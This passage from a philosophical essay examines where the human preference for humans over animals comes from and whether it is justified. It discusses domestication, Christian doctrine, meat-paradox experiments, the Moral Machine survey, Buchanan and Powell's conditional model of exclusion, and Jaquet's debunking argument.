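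These customs could have other explanations. A rule against eating too much emu might conserve emus or mark clan membership, whether or not anyone feels guilty about killing them. In a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Serpell wrote that his theory would be in trouble if subsistence hunters anywhere killed indiscriminately without qualms, ritual or fear of retribution. He had found no such people, except possibly the Valley Bisa. This is some evidence for his theory, but he was judging whether hunters felt uneasy from customs he already interpreted as signs of unease.

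Other anthropologists doubt that domestication was as sharp a change as Ingold claims. *Sacrifice and the ideal hunt* traces the domestication of reindeer to hunters who used sacrifice to control the accidents of the hunt. The Eveny of Siberia consecrate certain reindeer, in a relationship that tames the animal but also involves trust. In *Architectures of domestication*, Anderson, Loovers and colleagues also reject a sharp division between domination and mutual benefit in the North. These cases make it less likely that contempt for animals came automatically with owning them.

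Domestication is still the most plausible of the three dates, because it changed nearly everyone's daily dealings with animals. But we lack the decisive comparison between the choices of herders and those of people without livestock. Hunters today are also imperfect stand-ins for people of 15,000 years ago. Chumpi, for example, has a shotgun, and his wife has a garden. Even good evidence for this date wouldn't rule out evolution. The ability to digest milk in adulthood spread among herding peoples after they domesticated cattle, so a preference that is only 10,000 years old could in principle have a genetic basis.

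### Greek and Christian doctrine

For much of Western history, educated people believed that everything in the universe had a fixed rank. *Science and Speciesism* (Hopster, 2022) traces this ranking, known as the Great Chain of Being, to Aristotle's biology. Medieval Christian scholars put God at the top, followed by angels, humans, animals, plants and minerals. Darwin undermined the idea of a fixed order, but he still routinely wrote of "higher" and "lower" animals.

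The historian Lynn White gave religion most of the blame in *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* (1967). He called Western Christianity the most human-centered religion in history. Pagans had believed that every tree and stream had a guardian spirit, which they had to placate before cutting the tree or damming the stream. White argued that Christianity, by banishing these spirits, let people exploit nature without worrying about its feelings. The Achuar illustrate his argument, since Chumpi believed that such a spirit had punished him.

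But White was explaining how people came to damage nature, not why they would save a human before an animal. Farmers had been slaughtering livestock for thousands of years before Aristotle was born. The Taiwanese students who answered Petrinovich's dilemmas much as Americans did came from a largely non-Christian background. Not everyone accepted the Great Chain, even in Europe. Plutarch, for instance, worried that killing an animal might mean killing a reincarnated human.

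The Great Chain also doesn't fit the details of the preference very well. Its believers ranked whole kinds of being, so an individual shared the rank of its kind whatever its own abilities. That could explain why people put a severely impaired human above a clever chimpanzee. But it also implies that people should rank an alien higher if its species is typically clever, and the Atlan experiment in *Humans first* found no significant effect of that kind. Ordinary people may have absorbed the conclusion that humans outrank animals without the theory behind it. In that case the theory does little to explain where the conclusion came from, since people could have reached it by raising livestock.

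### Early modern Europe

The latest of the three dates has the best written record, but part of that record counts against it. Keith Thomas's *Man and the Natural World* (1983), a history of English attitudes between 1500 and 1800, reports that preachers at the start of the period commonly taught that God had made animals for human use. Thomas describes how that confidence weakened as townspeople kept pets, naturalists studied animals for their own sake and writers condemned cruelty. He is documenting the early decline of a belief in human supremacy that must have formed before the period began.

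Descartes is usually criticized for comparing animals to machines. Hopster mentions a more charitable reading, that Descartes mainly wanted to express high hopes for what machines could do. By the middle of the eighteenth century, English people commonly regarded the mistreatment of animals as a moral matter, but people kept eating animals as concern for their pain grew. Although Jeremy Bentham asked of animals, "Can they suffer?", he had no objection to killing them when humans benefited.

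The way Europeans thought about animals may well have changed. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children and hanged the guilty ones, which would make little sense if they saw pigs as machines. But the judges hardly thought of pigs as equals, and the villagers who watched the hangings ate pork. Early modern philosophy is a good explanation of the idea that animals are raw material, but it doesn't explain well why people put humans first, because they had been doing so long before.

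### Eating meat and thinking less of cows

Whatever started the preference, eating meat may help keep it going. Most people who eat meat also think it wrong to hurt animals unnecessarily, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. It should cause cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their own beliefs. People can relieve it by giving up meat, but it is easier to decide that cows don't feel much or don't matter much.

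Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian tested this in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010). They gave 108 people either dried beef or dried nuts to eat. The participants then marked which animals on a list they felt obliged to show moral concern for, and rated a cow's moral status and capacity to suffer. Those who had eaten beef marked fewer animals and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef affected ratings of the cow's capacity to suffer only indirectly, through its effect on the moral status people gave the cow. Because the researchers decided who ate what, the results can't be explained simply by people who care less about animals eating more meat.

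Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues followed this up with three studies in *Don't mind meat?* (2012). In the first, participants attributed less mind to animals they considered more suitable to eat. In the second, meat eaters read about a cow and a sheep, one of which would move to another paddock to graze while the other would be slaughtered and sold as meat in supermarkets. They attributed less mind to the animal bound for slaughter. In the third, participants wrote about how meat is produced while expecting to taste either meat or fruit. Those who expected meat denied animals' minds more, and this denial was associated with feeling less bad.

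The last result is the best evidence that discomfort drives the process. It also resembles the way Amazonian shamans remove an animal's personhood before people eat it. But the shaman and his clients admit that the animal was a person until he intervened, while the student about to eat beef decides that the cow never had much of a mind.

A related experiment suggests that discomfort isn't always necessary. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) told people about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea and varied whether the locals regarded it as food. Calling it food led participants to think it less able to suffer, and so less deserving of concern. Whether humans had killed it made no difference. The participants had presumably never eaten tree kangaroo and had nothing to feel guilty about, so the label "food" may reduce concern by itself. This supports the cultural explanation, since each society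 decides which animals get the label, but it also suggests that dissonance is only part of the mechanism.

The same few psychologists ran all these experiments, with fairly small samples, so a large independent repeat of the beef-and-nuts study would be worth more than another variation on it. The experiments also didn't measure species discounting itself, since someone who wrongly believes that cows feel little pain can neglect them while giving equal weight to equal pain. The beef-and-nuts study comes closer because its participants answered direct questions about moral status, but they didn't compare the cow with a human, and those who ate nuts would presumably still have saved a person first.

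Larger samples suggest that meat eating explains only a little of why some people discount animals more than others. Jaquet, who uses dissonance to argue that the belief in human priority is unjustified, pooled three studies in *A debunking argument against speciesism* (2019) and left out the vegetarians. Among the roughly 1,500 people left, how often they ate meat had a correlation of 0.17 with both how strongly they endorsed speciesism and how far they denied animals' minds. This means that one measure accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Even that small link could run in either direction, since people who care less about animals have less reason to avoid meat. Eating meat correlated more strongly, at 0.35, with believing that people need it.

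People can also deal with the discomfort without lowering their opinion of animals. *An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia and Germany* (Northrope, Howell and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways of doing this, including avoiding thoughts of slaughterhouses and not connecting meat with an animal. In earlier research, women used these indirect strategies more than men, who more often denied that animals suffer or appealed to humanity's place at the top of the food chain. In the paper's own survey of 798 people, half in each country, liking the taste of meat and feeling little empathy for farmed animals were among the best predictors of how often someone ate red meat or poultry. Many people may eat meat mainly because they enjoy it, and keep quite a high opinion of cows by not thinking about them while eating.

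Dissonance therefore seems more likely to maintain or deepen the preference than to create it, because a person who gave a pig's life the same weight as a child's would be unlikely to start eating bacon. For dissonance to arise, people must already value animals too little to give up meat for them, or have grown up eating it before they thought about the question. Children fit the second description well, and their late shift toward putting humans first would make sense if they feel the conflict only once they learn where meat comes from.

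### The self-driving car that must choose

If a particular culture created the preference, the preference should be weak or absent where that culture didn't reach. The largest relevant study is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) by Awad and colleagues. They built an online game in which a self-driving car is about to crash and the player decides who dies. The animals were cats and dogs. Players in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million decisions. Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2022) note in *Speciesism in everyday language* that people preferred cars that saved a human rather than a pet. This was one of the three strongest preferences worldwide, along with saving more lives and saving the young.

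Awad and colleagues sorted countries into three clusters by their pattern of answers. The preference for sparing humans over pets was much weaker in the cluster made up mostly of Latin American countries and places with French influence. It was stronger in the cluster with many Confucian and Islamic countries. This counts against the theory that Christianity produced the preference, since the countries in the first cluster are historically largely Catholic.

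The study is weaker evidence against the domestication theory. The players came from societies that have farmed for thousands of years, so a preference that arose with farming would turn up in all of them. The players also had internet access and tended to be young, male and educated, so they were probably more alike across countries than the general populations are. And a human usually has more to lose than a dog, but the game wasn't designed to separate that reason for favoring the human from species discounting.

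The study makes it implausible that any single doctrine is responsible for the preference. If people in Riyadh, Seoul and Chicago all put humans first, either the preference has a source older than their religions or they learned it from a similar way of life.

### The line, the discount and the excuses

Culture does least to explain why people notice who is human and tend to rank their own kind highest, since the Achuar do both. Cultures differ greatly over whether the line between humans and animals separates persons from things. Modern Europeans mostly think it does, though many make an exception for dogs, while the Achuar and the Cree don't. Western thought probably did create the idea of a great divide between humans and every other species. But people can give animals less weight without that idea, as herders seem to.

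The size of the discount probably depends much more on culture. Leach and colleagues used a computer model to measure which words tend to occur in similar contexts in billions of words from English conversations, films, books and websites. Words for humans were closer to words for concern and value than words for many other animals were, but words for pets were also closer than words for most other animals. Nothing about evolution makes dogs and horses worthier than pigs, so English speakers must have learned that distinction from how people around them live with each animal. If custom can make people value dogs so much more than pigs, it can presumably also change how much less they value pigs than humans. But this argument extends a finding about how people rank animals to how they rank animals against humans. Because the comparison between hunters and herders is missing, it also remains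 uncertain how large the gap between humans and animals would be without farming.

The evidence for culture is strongest for the justifications people give for eating animals. Northrope and colleagues describe the standard modern ones as the four Ns: eating meat is normal, natural, necessary and nice. People who endorse these more strongly feel less guilty about eating meat. A medieval scholar would have cited the order of creation instead, and a Cree hunter would say that the caribou gave itself to him out of pity for his hunger. These explanations contradict one another, and people learn them from those around them, but all three groups eat meat.

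## Buchanan and Powell on whether evolved exclusion is fixed

If custom largely determines how far below humans people rank animals, changing the customs should change the ranking. Some writers doubt that such changes can go very far, because they think natural selection shaped human morality to favor insiders. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Buchanan and Powell call these writers evoconservatives and argue against them. Buchanan and Powell accept that people evolved a tendency to deny outsiders moral concern, but think it develops mainly where outsiders seem dangerous. Their argument works fairly well for foreigners but less well for animals, which people mostly exploit rather than fear.

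### The evoconservative view

Evoconservatives rely on a widely held account of how morality evolved. As Buchanan and Powell tell it, our ancestors began to hunt mammoths and other dangerous animals roughly 400,000 years ago, with little more than stone-tipped spears. These hunts required cooperation, and people would not join the next one if one man had kept all the meat from the last. Groups whose members shared the meat and punished cheats therefore ate better, grew larger and won more fights against other groups.

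Punishing a cheat is risky, and the rest of the group benefits whether or not they help. Some theorists think natural selection could favor such punishment only if groups with many punishers often destroyed or displaced groups with few. On this account, morality helped people compete with outsiders, and anyone who was too generous to outsiders weakened her own side.

Early humans may not have fought one another often. Archaeologists have found no cave paintings of battles and no skeletons with embedded spear points from the period when morality probably emerged. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly argues that real warfare began only with farming. Buchanan and Powell still think that conflict between groups shaped morality, partly because children everywhere seem to favor their own group from about the age of three.

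Evoconservatives infer that concern for outsiders will always demand sacrifice and be easily lost. Sauer separates two claims in their view. The first is that some progressive changes conflict with the minds people have inherited, and the second is that this conflict supports conservative conclusions in morals or politics. Some evoconservatives apply their view to animals. The philosopher Stephen Asma argues that moral emotions evolved for family and friends and can't extend to all strangers and animals. The judge Richard Posner used similar reasoning in a 2001 debate with Peter Singer to defend treating animals differently because of their species.

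Buchanan and Powell call a morality inclusive if it doesn't restrict moral standing by group, and they count species as a group along with race and nationality. They find four claims about inclusive morality in the evoconservatives' writings:

| Evoconservative claim | Buchanan and Powell's answer |
|---|---|
| People may admire an inclusive morality, but they can't live by one | Many people already do, and they pay for the laws and institutions that it requires |
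| Inclusive practices won't last | They are recent, but so are modern states, and no theory shows that practices must collapse if they go against evolved tendencies |
| People have nearly reached the limit of their concern | Citizens already accept duties to millions of compatriots they will never meet, so it's unclear why concern should have to stop at the border |
| Attempts to widen concern will meet resistance | Probably, but that doesn't tell us whether any particular attempt will fail |

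### Concern that evolution doesn't predict

Buchanan and Powell point out that many countries punish cruelty to animals and ban blood sports, and that some forbid experiments on great apes. Taxpayers also support people with severe disabilities, and donors help strangers abroad. If morality were only a tool for cooperation within groups, people would have no reason to care about anyone who can neither help nor harm their group. Buchanan and Powell call the mismatch between this view and these practices the "inclusivist anomaly". In a 2015 article in *Ethics*, which Sauer cites, they describe the widening of moral concern as a series of "inclusivist shifts".

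Concern for animals is especially hard to explain. Early human groups depended on animals for meat, skins and bone, and later for labor. Buchanan and Powell reason that a group that gave animals moral standing would have limited its use of them and competed less well against groups that didn't.

They then consider whether evolution could explain inclusion less directly, perhaps because including others now benefits those who do it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that modern weapons let poor and oppressed people retaliate, so ignoring their interests has become dangerous. But hens can't retaliate, and people still profit from exploiting them. Kitcher also suggests that domestication created a wider cooperative society that includes animals, but this seems to fit sheepdogs better than farmed chickens.

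Mental abilities that evolved for another reason may have made inclusion possible, but they can't explain why it arose when it did, or why some people became more inclusive and others didn't. If inclusion were simply a by-product of those abilities, we would expect it to appear along with them. Female spotted hyenas, for example, have an enlarged clitoris as a side effect of the extra testosterone that came with selection for aggression, and the two traits appear together. People, however, had all the relevant mental abilities for tens of thousands of years before many of them condemned slavery or cruelty to animals.

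A third possibility is that television and photographs trigger empathy that evolved for companions. Buchanan and Powell doubt that this explanation is enough, because people can easily withhold empathy even at close range. Most victims of the Rwandan genocide died within arm's reach of their killers, who were often their neighbors.

Buchanan and Powell conclude that inclusion depends on people's ability to examine the rules they live by, notice that some are arbitrary, and change them. They don't think reasoning is enough, since people have also reasoned their way into excluding others. So a full explanation has to identify the conditions in which reasoning widens concern.

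The anomaly is good evidence that people can care about animals, but much weaker evidence that they could stop discounting by species. Buchanan and Powell mainly discuss whether animals count, while species discounting concerns how much they count. All the reforms they cite could happen in a society that gave humans far more weight than animals. Someone can support a ban on dogfighting and still think that a dog's pain counts a tenth as much as a person's equal pain. Humane slaughter laws restrict how people may kill a pig, but they assume that people may kill it.

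Buchanan and Powell may also exaggerate how much early humans would have lost by caring about animals. The Achuar and the Cree regard many animals as persons and hunt them anyway. If ancestral hunters did the same, they could have granted animals some kind of moral standing without giving up meat. Concern for animals would then be older and less surprising than Buchanan and Powell suppose.

### Armor that grows only when needed

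Even if evolution doesn't rule out inclusion, it might have left people with a permanent bias against outsiders. Buchanan and Powell propose instead that exclusion is a conditional response to signs of threat, as they had already done in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016).

Buchanan and Powell compare evolved exclusion to the armor of water fleas. Some of these tiny crustaceans grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemicals from predators in the water where they develop. Armor takes energy to build and slows a flea down, so it is worth having only where predators are a likely threat. Water fleas often reproduce by cloning, so genetically identical sisters can look quite different if only one grows up among predators. Biologists call such a trait adaptively plastic.

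In Buchanan and Powell's model, the human equivalent of the predator's scent is any cue that used to indicate danger from other groups, such as infectious disease, scarce resources or violence. Exclusion, like armor, has drawbacks. People who treated every stranger as an enemy would have lost the chance to trade, marry and make alliances with other groups, as our ancestors did. Selection should therefore have favored people who could be hostile or friendly as circumstances required. Buchanan and Powell think the mechanism is more like a dial than a switch, since people can be inclusive in some ways and not others.

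Buchanan and Powell also consider a different history, in which the earliest humans lived in tiny families and cooperated with everyone they met, because nearly everyone was a relative. Culture would then have taught people to exclude strangers once groups grew and began to compete. Buchanan and Powell think the evidence favors their own model, but on either history people are capable of both including strangers and excluding them.

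Several kinds of evidence fit the model. Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill found that people tend to be more xenophobic where infectious disease is common. Hostility to minorities and foreigners tends to increase in severe recessions, and outbreaks such as Ebola have led people to demand harsh treatment of immigrants. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in many societies play a game in which one player offers a stranger part of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. Players from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. Buchanan and Powell attribute this to markets giving people a reason to see strangers as partners.

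Much of this evidence is correlational. Places with more disease also tend to be poorer and worse governed, so it's hard to tell which condition makes people wary of strangers. Buchanan and Powell admit that nobody knows how the cues would produce the response during a person's development.

Buchanan and Powell are also vague about when the cues act. A water flea responds to predators while it is growing, and they often describe human exclusion as developing the same way. But they also think leaders can turn adults against a group by making it seem dangerous, as Nazi propagandists did when they compared Jews to plague-carrying rats. They stress that the danger needn't be real, because people respond to what they believe. Frightening adults in this way would require a mechanism that stays adjustable for life. If the cues act mainly in childhood, a country that became safe might have to wait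 a generation before attitudes changed.

### Do the cues work for animals?

All of that evidence concerns human outsiders. For animals, Buchanan and Powell have little more than a rough historical correlation. Concern for animals, like condemnation of slavery, became widespread after productivity began to rise in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it becomes common and stable only where people are safe and prosperous.

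The vegetarian traditions of Asia are an obvious problem for this idea, since they are far older than modern prosperity. Buchanan and Powell reply that Jains, Hindus and Buddhists may avoid meat to escape the cycle of reincarnation, not because they think animals matter in themselves. But people who believe that killing an animal will harm them in their next life may well believe this because they think killing it is wrong.

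Some of the cues could plausibly affect concern for animals. Fear of infection may be one reason people dislike rats, and a shepherd who loses lambs to wolves probably has less sympathy for wolves than a city dweller does. But fear doesn't explain how people treat chickens. Farmers may have to kill a whole flock if it catches bird flu, but they send healthy flocks to slaughter too.

Scarcity might matter too, because a hungry family may eat an ox it would otherwise have spared. But the family wouldn't resent the ox as a rival, as it would a neighboring tribe that took its food. Prosperity makes meat easier to give up, because people can afford other food, but it also makes meat easier to buy. People in rich countries generally eat more of it than people in poor ones.

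In Buchanan and Powell's model, safety alone isn't enough to make people include outsiders. People also need incentives to cooperate with them, and markets are the main example. A merchant who deals fairly with foreigners may gain them as customers, but hens can't become customers, so he doesn't have this incentive to treat them well. The market also rewards him for selling eggs as cheaply as possible, which may make him harsher to animals even as it makes him kinder to foreigners.

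Buchanan and Powell themselves report that, among human groups, hostility to outsiders varies a good deal between cultures, but favoritism toward insiders varies less and can lead to serious discrimination without any hostility. This creates the biggest difficulty. If safety mainly reduces hostility, it will do little for the animals people eat, since people mostly discount these animals without being hostile to them.

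The available data on choices between humans and animals also show little sign that concern for animals is a luxury good. Americans are richer and safer than most people in history, yet large majorities of American adults put a human before an equally capable chimpanzee. In the *Moral Machine* game, the preference for humans over pets was weakest in a cluster of mostly Latin American countries, which are not among the world's safest or richest. Threat could still have a modest effect that these studies weren't designed to detect. Researchers could look for one during epidemics and recessions. If fear makes people harsher toward both immigrants and farm animals, the two attitudes may share a mechanism, but if it affects only their attitude to immigrants, the threat model probably doesn't explain species discounting.

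### Local ties and unreasoned change

Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, accept much of the conditional model and call it a clear advance. But they think the contrast between good inclusion and bad exclusion leaves out attachments to family, friends and neighborhoods, which favor some people over others without being corrupt. They cite a study of more than 1.5 million people in 166 countries that found strong social relationships were virtually necessary for being very happy. They also worry that the global markets and large states that helped spread inclusive values have damaged the communities where such relationships thrive.

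This caution is reasonable when applied to foreigners and neighbors, but it gives less support to discounting animals because of their species. People form local attachments to particular individuals, often including a dog, not to humanity as a whole.

Brownstein and Kelly also think the book gives reasoning too large a role. Buchanan and Powell doubt that theories of cultural evolution, in which ideas and customs spread or die out somewhat as genes do, can explain the major inclusive reforms, because those reforms involved critical reflection. Brownstein and Kelly reply that reflection can be one source of new ideas in cultural evolution, and that much slower processes had already built the institutions that let reformers succeed. They see no reason to count a change as moral progress only if people reasoned their way to it.

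Suppose a meat substitute became so cheap and tasty that most people stopped eating animals without ever thinking about ethics. They would no longer have a motive to tell themselves that cows don't feel much. The experiments on beef and nuts suggest that they might then think more highly of cows, and they could come to find the argument that animals matter persuasive after changing their diet rather than before.

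An evoconservative could also accept the whole conditional model and say it proves her point. If inclusion is stable only where people are safe and rich, it will fail in wars and famines, when outsiders most need protection. Buchanan and Powell can fairly reply that people can prevent some wars and famines, so better public health and fairer institutions are part of moral progress. That is a good answer to someone who thinks exclusion is inevitable, but it wouldn't reassure anyone who hoped prosperity would protect animals, since rich, peaceful countries also have factory farms.

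### Safe societies and stubborn customs

The model may be limited as an account of attitudes to animals, but it shows that a trait's origin is a poor guide to how long it will last. Water fleas evolved the ability to grow armor, but those raised away from predators don't grow any. If exclusion works the same way, it could fade within a few generations of peace and prosperity, without any genetic change.

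A custom, by contrast, can outlive the conditions that produced it. Buchanan and Powell cite the honor culture of the American South, which one theory traces to Scotch-Irish herders. Livestock are easy to steal, and in places without effective police a herder protected himself by being known for violent revenge. The South has long had police, yet its honor culture has been slow to change. People had built other norms around it, which helped sustain it.

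Buchanan and Powell also draw on models by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in which punishment can keep almost any norm stable, even one that benefits nobody. Much more than punishment supports the norm that people may use animals. Farmers and butchers earn their living from it, the law treats animals as property, and families hand down meat recipes. None of these depends on an evolved bias, and a society could keep them all long after it stopped needing meat. So even if species discounting is entirely cultural, it could easily outlast an evolved suspicion of foreigners.

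Institutions can also protect animals from people who don't care about them. Taxpayers fund care for disabled strangers without loving them, and a slaughterhouse worker who feels nothing for cattle may still stun them properly because an inspector is watching. So even an evolved indifference that never faded wouldn't have to determine how people treat animals. (It could still determine what they would choose if nobody made them do otherwise, and whether they would endorse that choice on reflection is a separate matter.)

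If safety did weaken an evolved bias, though, the bias could return without anyone teaching it, just as a flea with no armor can have armored offspring as soon as predators arrive. A society that had stopped discounting animals because life was easy might start again in its first bad famine, even if no living person had been raised to discount them. If the discounting had been purely cultural, a society that had forgotten it would have to reinvent it, though hungry people would probably do so fairly quickly.

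## Jaquet's argument from tribal origins and Williams's defense of loyalty to humans

How long people will go on putting humans first doesn't determine whether they should, but the origin of the preference may bear on that question. Jaquet argues that people aren't justified in believing that humans matter more than animals, because they believe it largely as a result of tribalism. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), defended putting humans first as a kind of loyalty, and it isn't obvious that an argument about the causes of beliefs can count against a loyalty.

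### How a belief loses its support

In an example of Jaquet's, Pam comes home on Sunday morning after a night out and sees a kangaroo sitting at her kitchen table. She believes that a kangaroo has broken in, until she remembers eating mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials. She could now run a debunking argument against her own belief:

1. Causal premise: Pam believes there is a kangaroo in her kitchen because of what she saw under the influence of the mushrooms.
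2. Epistemic premise: what people see under the influence of these mushrooms is a bad guide to whether there is a kangaroo in the room.
3. Conclusion: Pam's belief is unjustified.

It doesn't follow that the kitchen is empty, since a kangaroo might have broken in by coincidence. Philosophers call Pam's memory of the mushrooms an undercutting defeater, because it takes away her reason for the belief without giving her a reason to believe the opposite. If she also had a perfectly reliable burglar alarm that hadn't gone off, she would have a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false.

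Jaquet's own argument has the same form. People believe that human interests matter more than the similar interests of animals largely because of tribalism, tribalism is a bad guide to what matters, and so the belief is unjustified. This doesn't show that humans and animals matter equally, so he adds another step. People who think about ethics mostly weigh conflicting intuitions against one another, so discrediting one intuition strengthens the case for those that conflict with it. Two intuitions conflict with the one that favors humans. It seems wrong to treat peaceful, intelligent aliens the way people treat animals, and it seems that a merely biological trait shouldn't affect how much anyone counts. With the intuition that favors humans discredited, these two remain, and Jaquet provisionally concludes that species discounting is wrong.

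The argument is most useful against people who defend the preference by pointing to how sure they are of it. In *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism*, Jaquet (2023) discusses a defense modeled on the philosopher G. E. Moore's reply to skeptics. A skeptic argues that you can't know you have hands, because you can't rule out that you are in a computer simulation. Moore's followers answer that they are surer that they have hands than that the skeptic's premises are true. Similarly, someone might reject the premise that humans matter more only if all humans differ from all animals in some morally relevant way, because she is surer that humans do matter more. Jaquet replies that confidence supports a belief only to the extent that its source is reliable. If you found out that you had swallowed a pill that makes people sure they know they have hands, whether or not they do, you could no longer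 appeal to how sure you felt.

### Two reasons to distrust tribalism

The evidence that tribalism causes the preference is mixed, as the experiments on alliances showed. Even if tribalism does cause it, Jaquet still needs to show that tribalism leads people to mistaken moral beliefs, and he gives two reasons to think it does.

One is that tribalism evolved. People who favored their own tribe left more descendants, and they would have done so whether or not outsiders really mattered less. If tribalism ever gave anyone a true moral belief, that was luck. Jaquet compares this to trusting Paul the Octopus, who "predicted" results at the 2010 soccer World Cup. Those who believed Paul were right, but an octopus's choices have nothing to do with who wins a soccer match. Some philosophers reply that evolution has led people toward moral truth indirectly, by making them think that survival is good,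 which it is. Jaquet gives the usual answer that nobody can assume this here, since the belief that survival is good is among the first that an evolutionary debunker would question.

His other reason, meant for readers who don't accept the first, is that tribalism has a bad record: it has produced a great many racist beliefs. In one study he cites, job applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more interview invitations than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. In another, covering twelve seasons of professional basketball, both Black and white referees were more likely to call fouls on players of the other race.

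These employers and referees made mistakes about facts, such as how qualified an applicant was. Someone who gives animals less moral weight because of their species, like most participants in *Humans first*, needn't get any facts wrong. The more relevant evidence about tribalism is therefore the purely moral beliefs it produces, such as the belief that Black people's lives matter less. Jaquet acknowledges that these are harder to study, because few people will admit to them. But nearly everyone now agrees that they are false, including people who put humans first, so he can count them against tribalism without assuming what he wants to prove.

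Partiality to family and friends makes tribalism's record harder to judge. Most people think they owe more to their children than to strangers, and they are probably right. If this belief also comes from tribalism, tribalism is sometimes a good guide. Jaquet answers that concern for relatives and friends comes from different mechanisms, because tribalism evolved to help people cooperate in groups too large for everyone to know each other. He adds that beliefs about duties to family may be unjustified too, since those mechanisms also evolved.

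The first answer is reasonable, but it doesn't cover compatriots, most of whom never meet. Jaquet allows in the 2023 chapter that people might have special duties to their compatriots. If they do, tribalism leads to some correct moral beliefs, and the question is whether humanity is more like a country or a race. He thinks it is more like a race. Citizens have a political relationship that would suffer if they treated one another as foreigners, but two people still belong to the same species however they treat each other or anyone else. This is a good argument, but it is an ordinary moral argument about which groups matter, and it doesn't depend on any claim about tribalism or how it evolved.

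### Subtracting the bad causes

Before he wrote about tribalism, Jaquet argued in *A debunking argument against speciesism* that the same belief comes from the discomfort of the meat paradox. His later chapter compares meat eaters to an environmentalist who drives an SUV and persuades himself that SUVs hardly affect the climate. If the environmentalist found out that he believed this only to feel better about his car, he should become much less sure of it.

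Jaquet and Florian Cova also tested the dissonance explanation in three experiments. Some participants first read about ethical reasons not to eat meat, which was supposed to increase their discomfort. They then agreed more strongly than the others with statements that put human interests first. This result fits the dissonance explanation, though people who feel lectured sometimes hold more firmly to their views for other reasons.

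Jaquet doesn't think he has to choose between the two causes, because belief comes in degrees. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence, and measure it from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). He borrows a principle from the philosopher Shaun Nichols, who holds that whatever credence is "uniquely contributed by defective processes" is unjustified. If C1 is a person's credence that humans matter more, C2 is the part that comes from dissonance and C3 the part that comes from tribalism, then at best her justified credence is

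C1 − (C2 + C3)

Jaquet gives no numbers, but suppose that C1 is 0.9, C2 is 0.3 and C3 is 0.2. Subtracting C2 and C3 from C1 leaves 0.4, so she should think that humans probably *don't* matter more.

The subtraction works only if the two causes act separately. The natural way to measure what a cause contributes is to ask how far the person's credence would drop without it. Here are three people who all start at 0.9:

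| How the causes work | Credence without dissonance | Credence without tribalism | What the formula leaves | Credence without either cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Partly together | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Either is enough alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

In the second row, the causes overlap. Perhaps discomfort about meat makes people think less of cows partly because they already see cows as outsiders. If 0.15 of the credence depends on both causes, the formula subtracts that 0.15 twice. Together the causes contribute only 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.35, so without them the person would still have a credence of 0.55 that humans matter more.

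The formula errs in the opposite direction for the third person. Either cause would keep her at 0.9 without the other, so neither makes a unique contribution. The formula therefore subtracts nothing and implies that her confidence is fully justified, even though she would lose more than half of it if both causes were removed. Jaquet says that the bad causes contribute "at least" C2 + C3, which allows for people like her but not for overlap.

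With more causes, the formula can give impossible results. Suppose that a person's credence is 0.9 only when three bad causes are all present, and that removing any one of them would lower it to 0.5. Subtracting 0.4 for each cause leaves −0.3, but a credence cannot be below 0.

Showing that these two influences are bad therefore doesn't by itself show that the belief's probability falls below one half. That would require finding out what people believe without either influence, which nobody has done. Vegetarians raised without meat have less to feel uncomfortable about, so they offer a partial comparison, but no group has grown up without tribalism.

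Lowering our credence that humans matter more to below one half might also change less than it seems to. Suppose the woman and the dog with broken legs have equal interests in the painkiller. Someone who gives 0.4 credence to the view that the woman matters more, and 0.6 to the view that the two matter equally, should still give her the only dose. Neither choice is wrong if they matter equally, but giving the dose to the dog is wrong if she matters more. The lower credence would make a difference where the animal has more at stake, as when a person would enjoy some bacon and a pig would lose its life.

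### Does the argument undermine all of morality?

The philosopher Guy Kahane has warned debunkers that their arguments may also discredit their own moral beliefs. If an evolved influence discredits the belief that humans matter more, and every moral belief comes from an evolved moral sense, then the belief that it is wrong to discount animals' interests because of their species is discredited too. Skeptics who distrust all moral beliefs would then be right.

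Jaquet accepts that this would follow if the moral sense as a whole were unreliable, but he thinks the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence against tribalism. People may have no separate moral sense, and may instead work out moral questions with the same general intelligence they use for arithmetic, which evolved because getting things right was useful. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Eyes that evolved for seeing things on Earth can also see stars, and intelligence that evolved for practical purposes might likewise let people grasp that stealing is wrong. One objection is that people disagree too much about morality for the moral sense to be reliable. Jaquet replies that they also agree about a great deal, and that philosophers disagree just as much about metaphysics.

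Jaquet's opponents can use the analogy too, and claim to grasp by intelligence alone that humans matter more. Jaquet will say that tribalism has interfered with their intuition, but then he has to make sure that nothing has interfered with the intuitions on his own side, which is what Kahane asked for.

The intuition about aliens doesn't do very well on that test. If moral concern evolved to help people find cooperative partners, peaceful, intelligent aliens would trigger it whether or not they mattered morally. People's sympathy for a whimpering dog may likewise come from feelings that evolved for other people. The intuition that mere biology is morally irrelevant seems safer, because it is hard to see how it would have helped anyone in an ancestral tribe. The test therefore leaves Jaquet with less support for his argument, though probably still some.

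### Kagan's draw and Hopster's tiebreakers

Kagan doubts that most people give animals' interests less weight because of their species, but he thinks someone who did would be entitled to. Singer gives weight only to beings that can feel, and Kagan says his only defense of that line is that it seems to matter. Many people find that the line between humans and animals seems to matter too. If Singer may rely on his intuition, so may they, and the debate ends in a draw.

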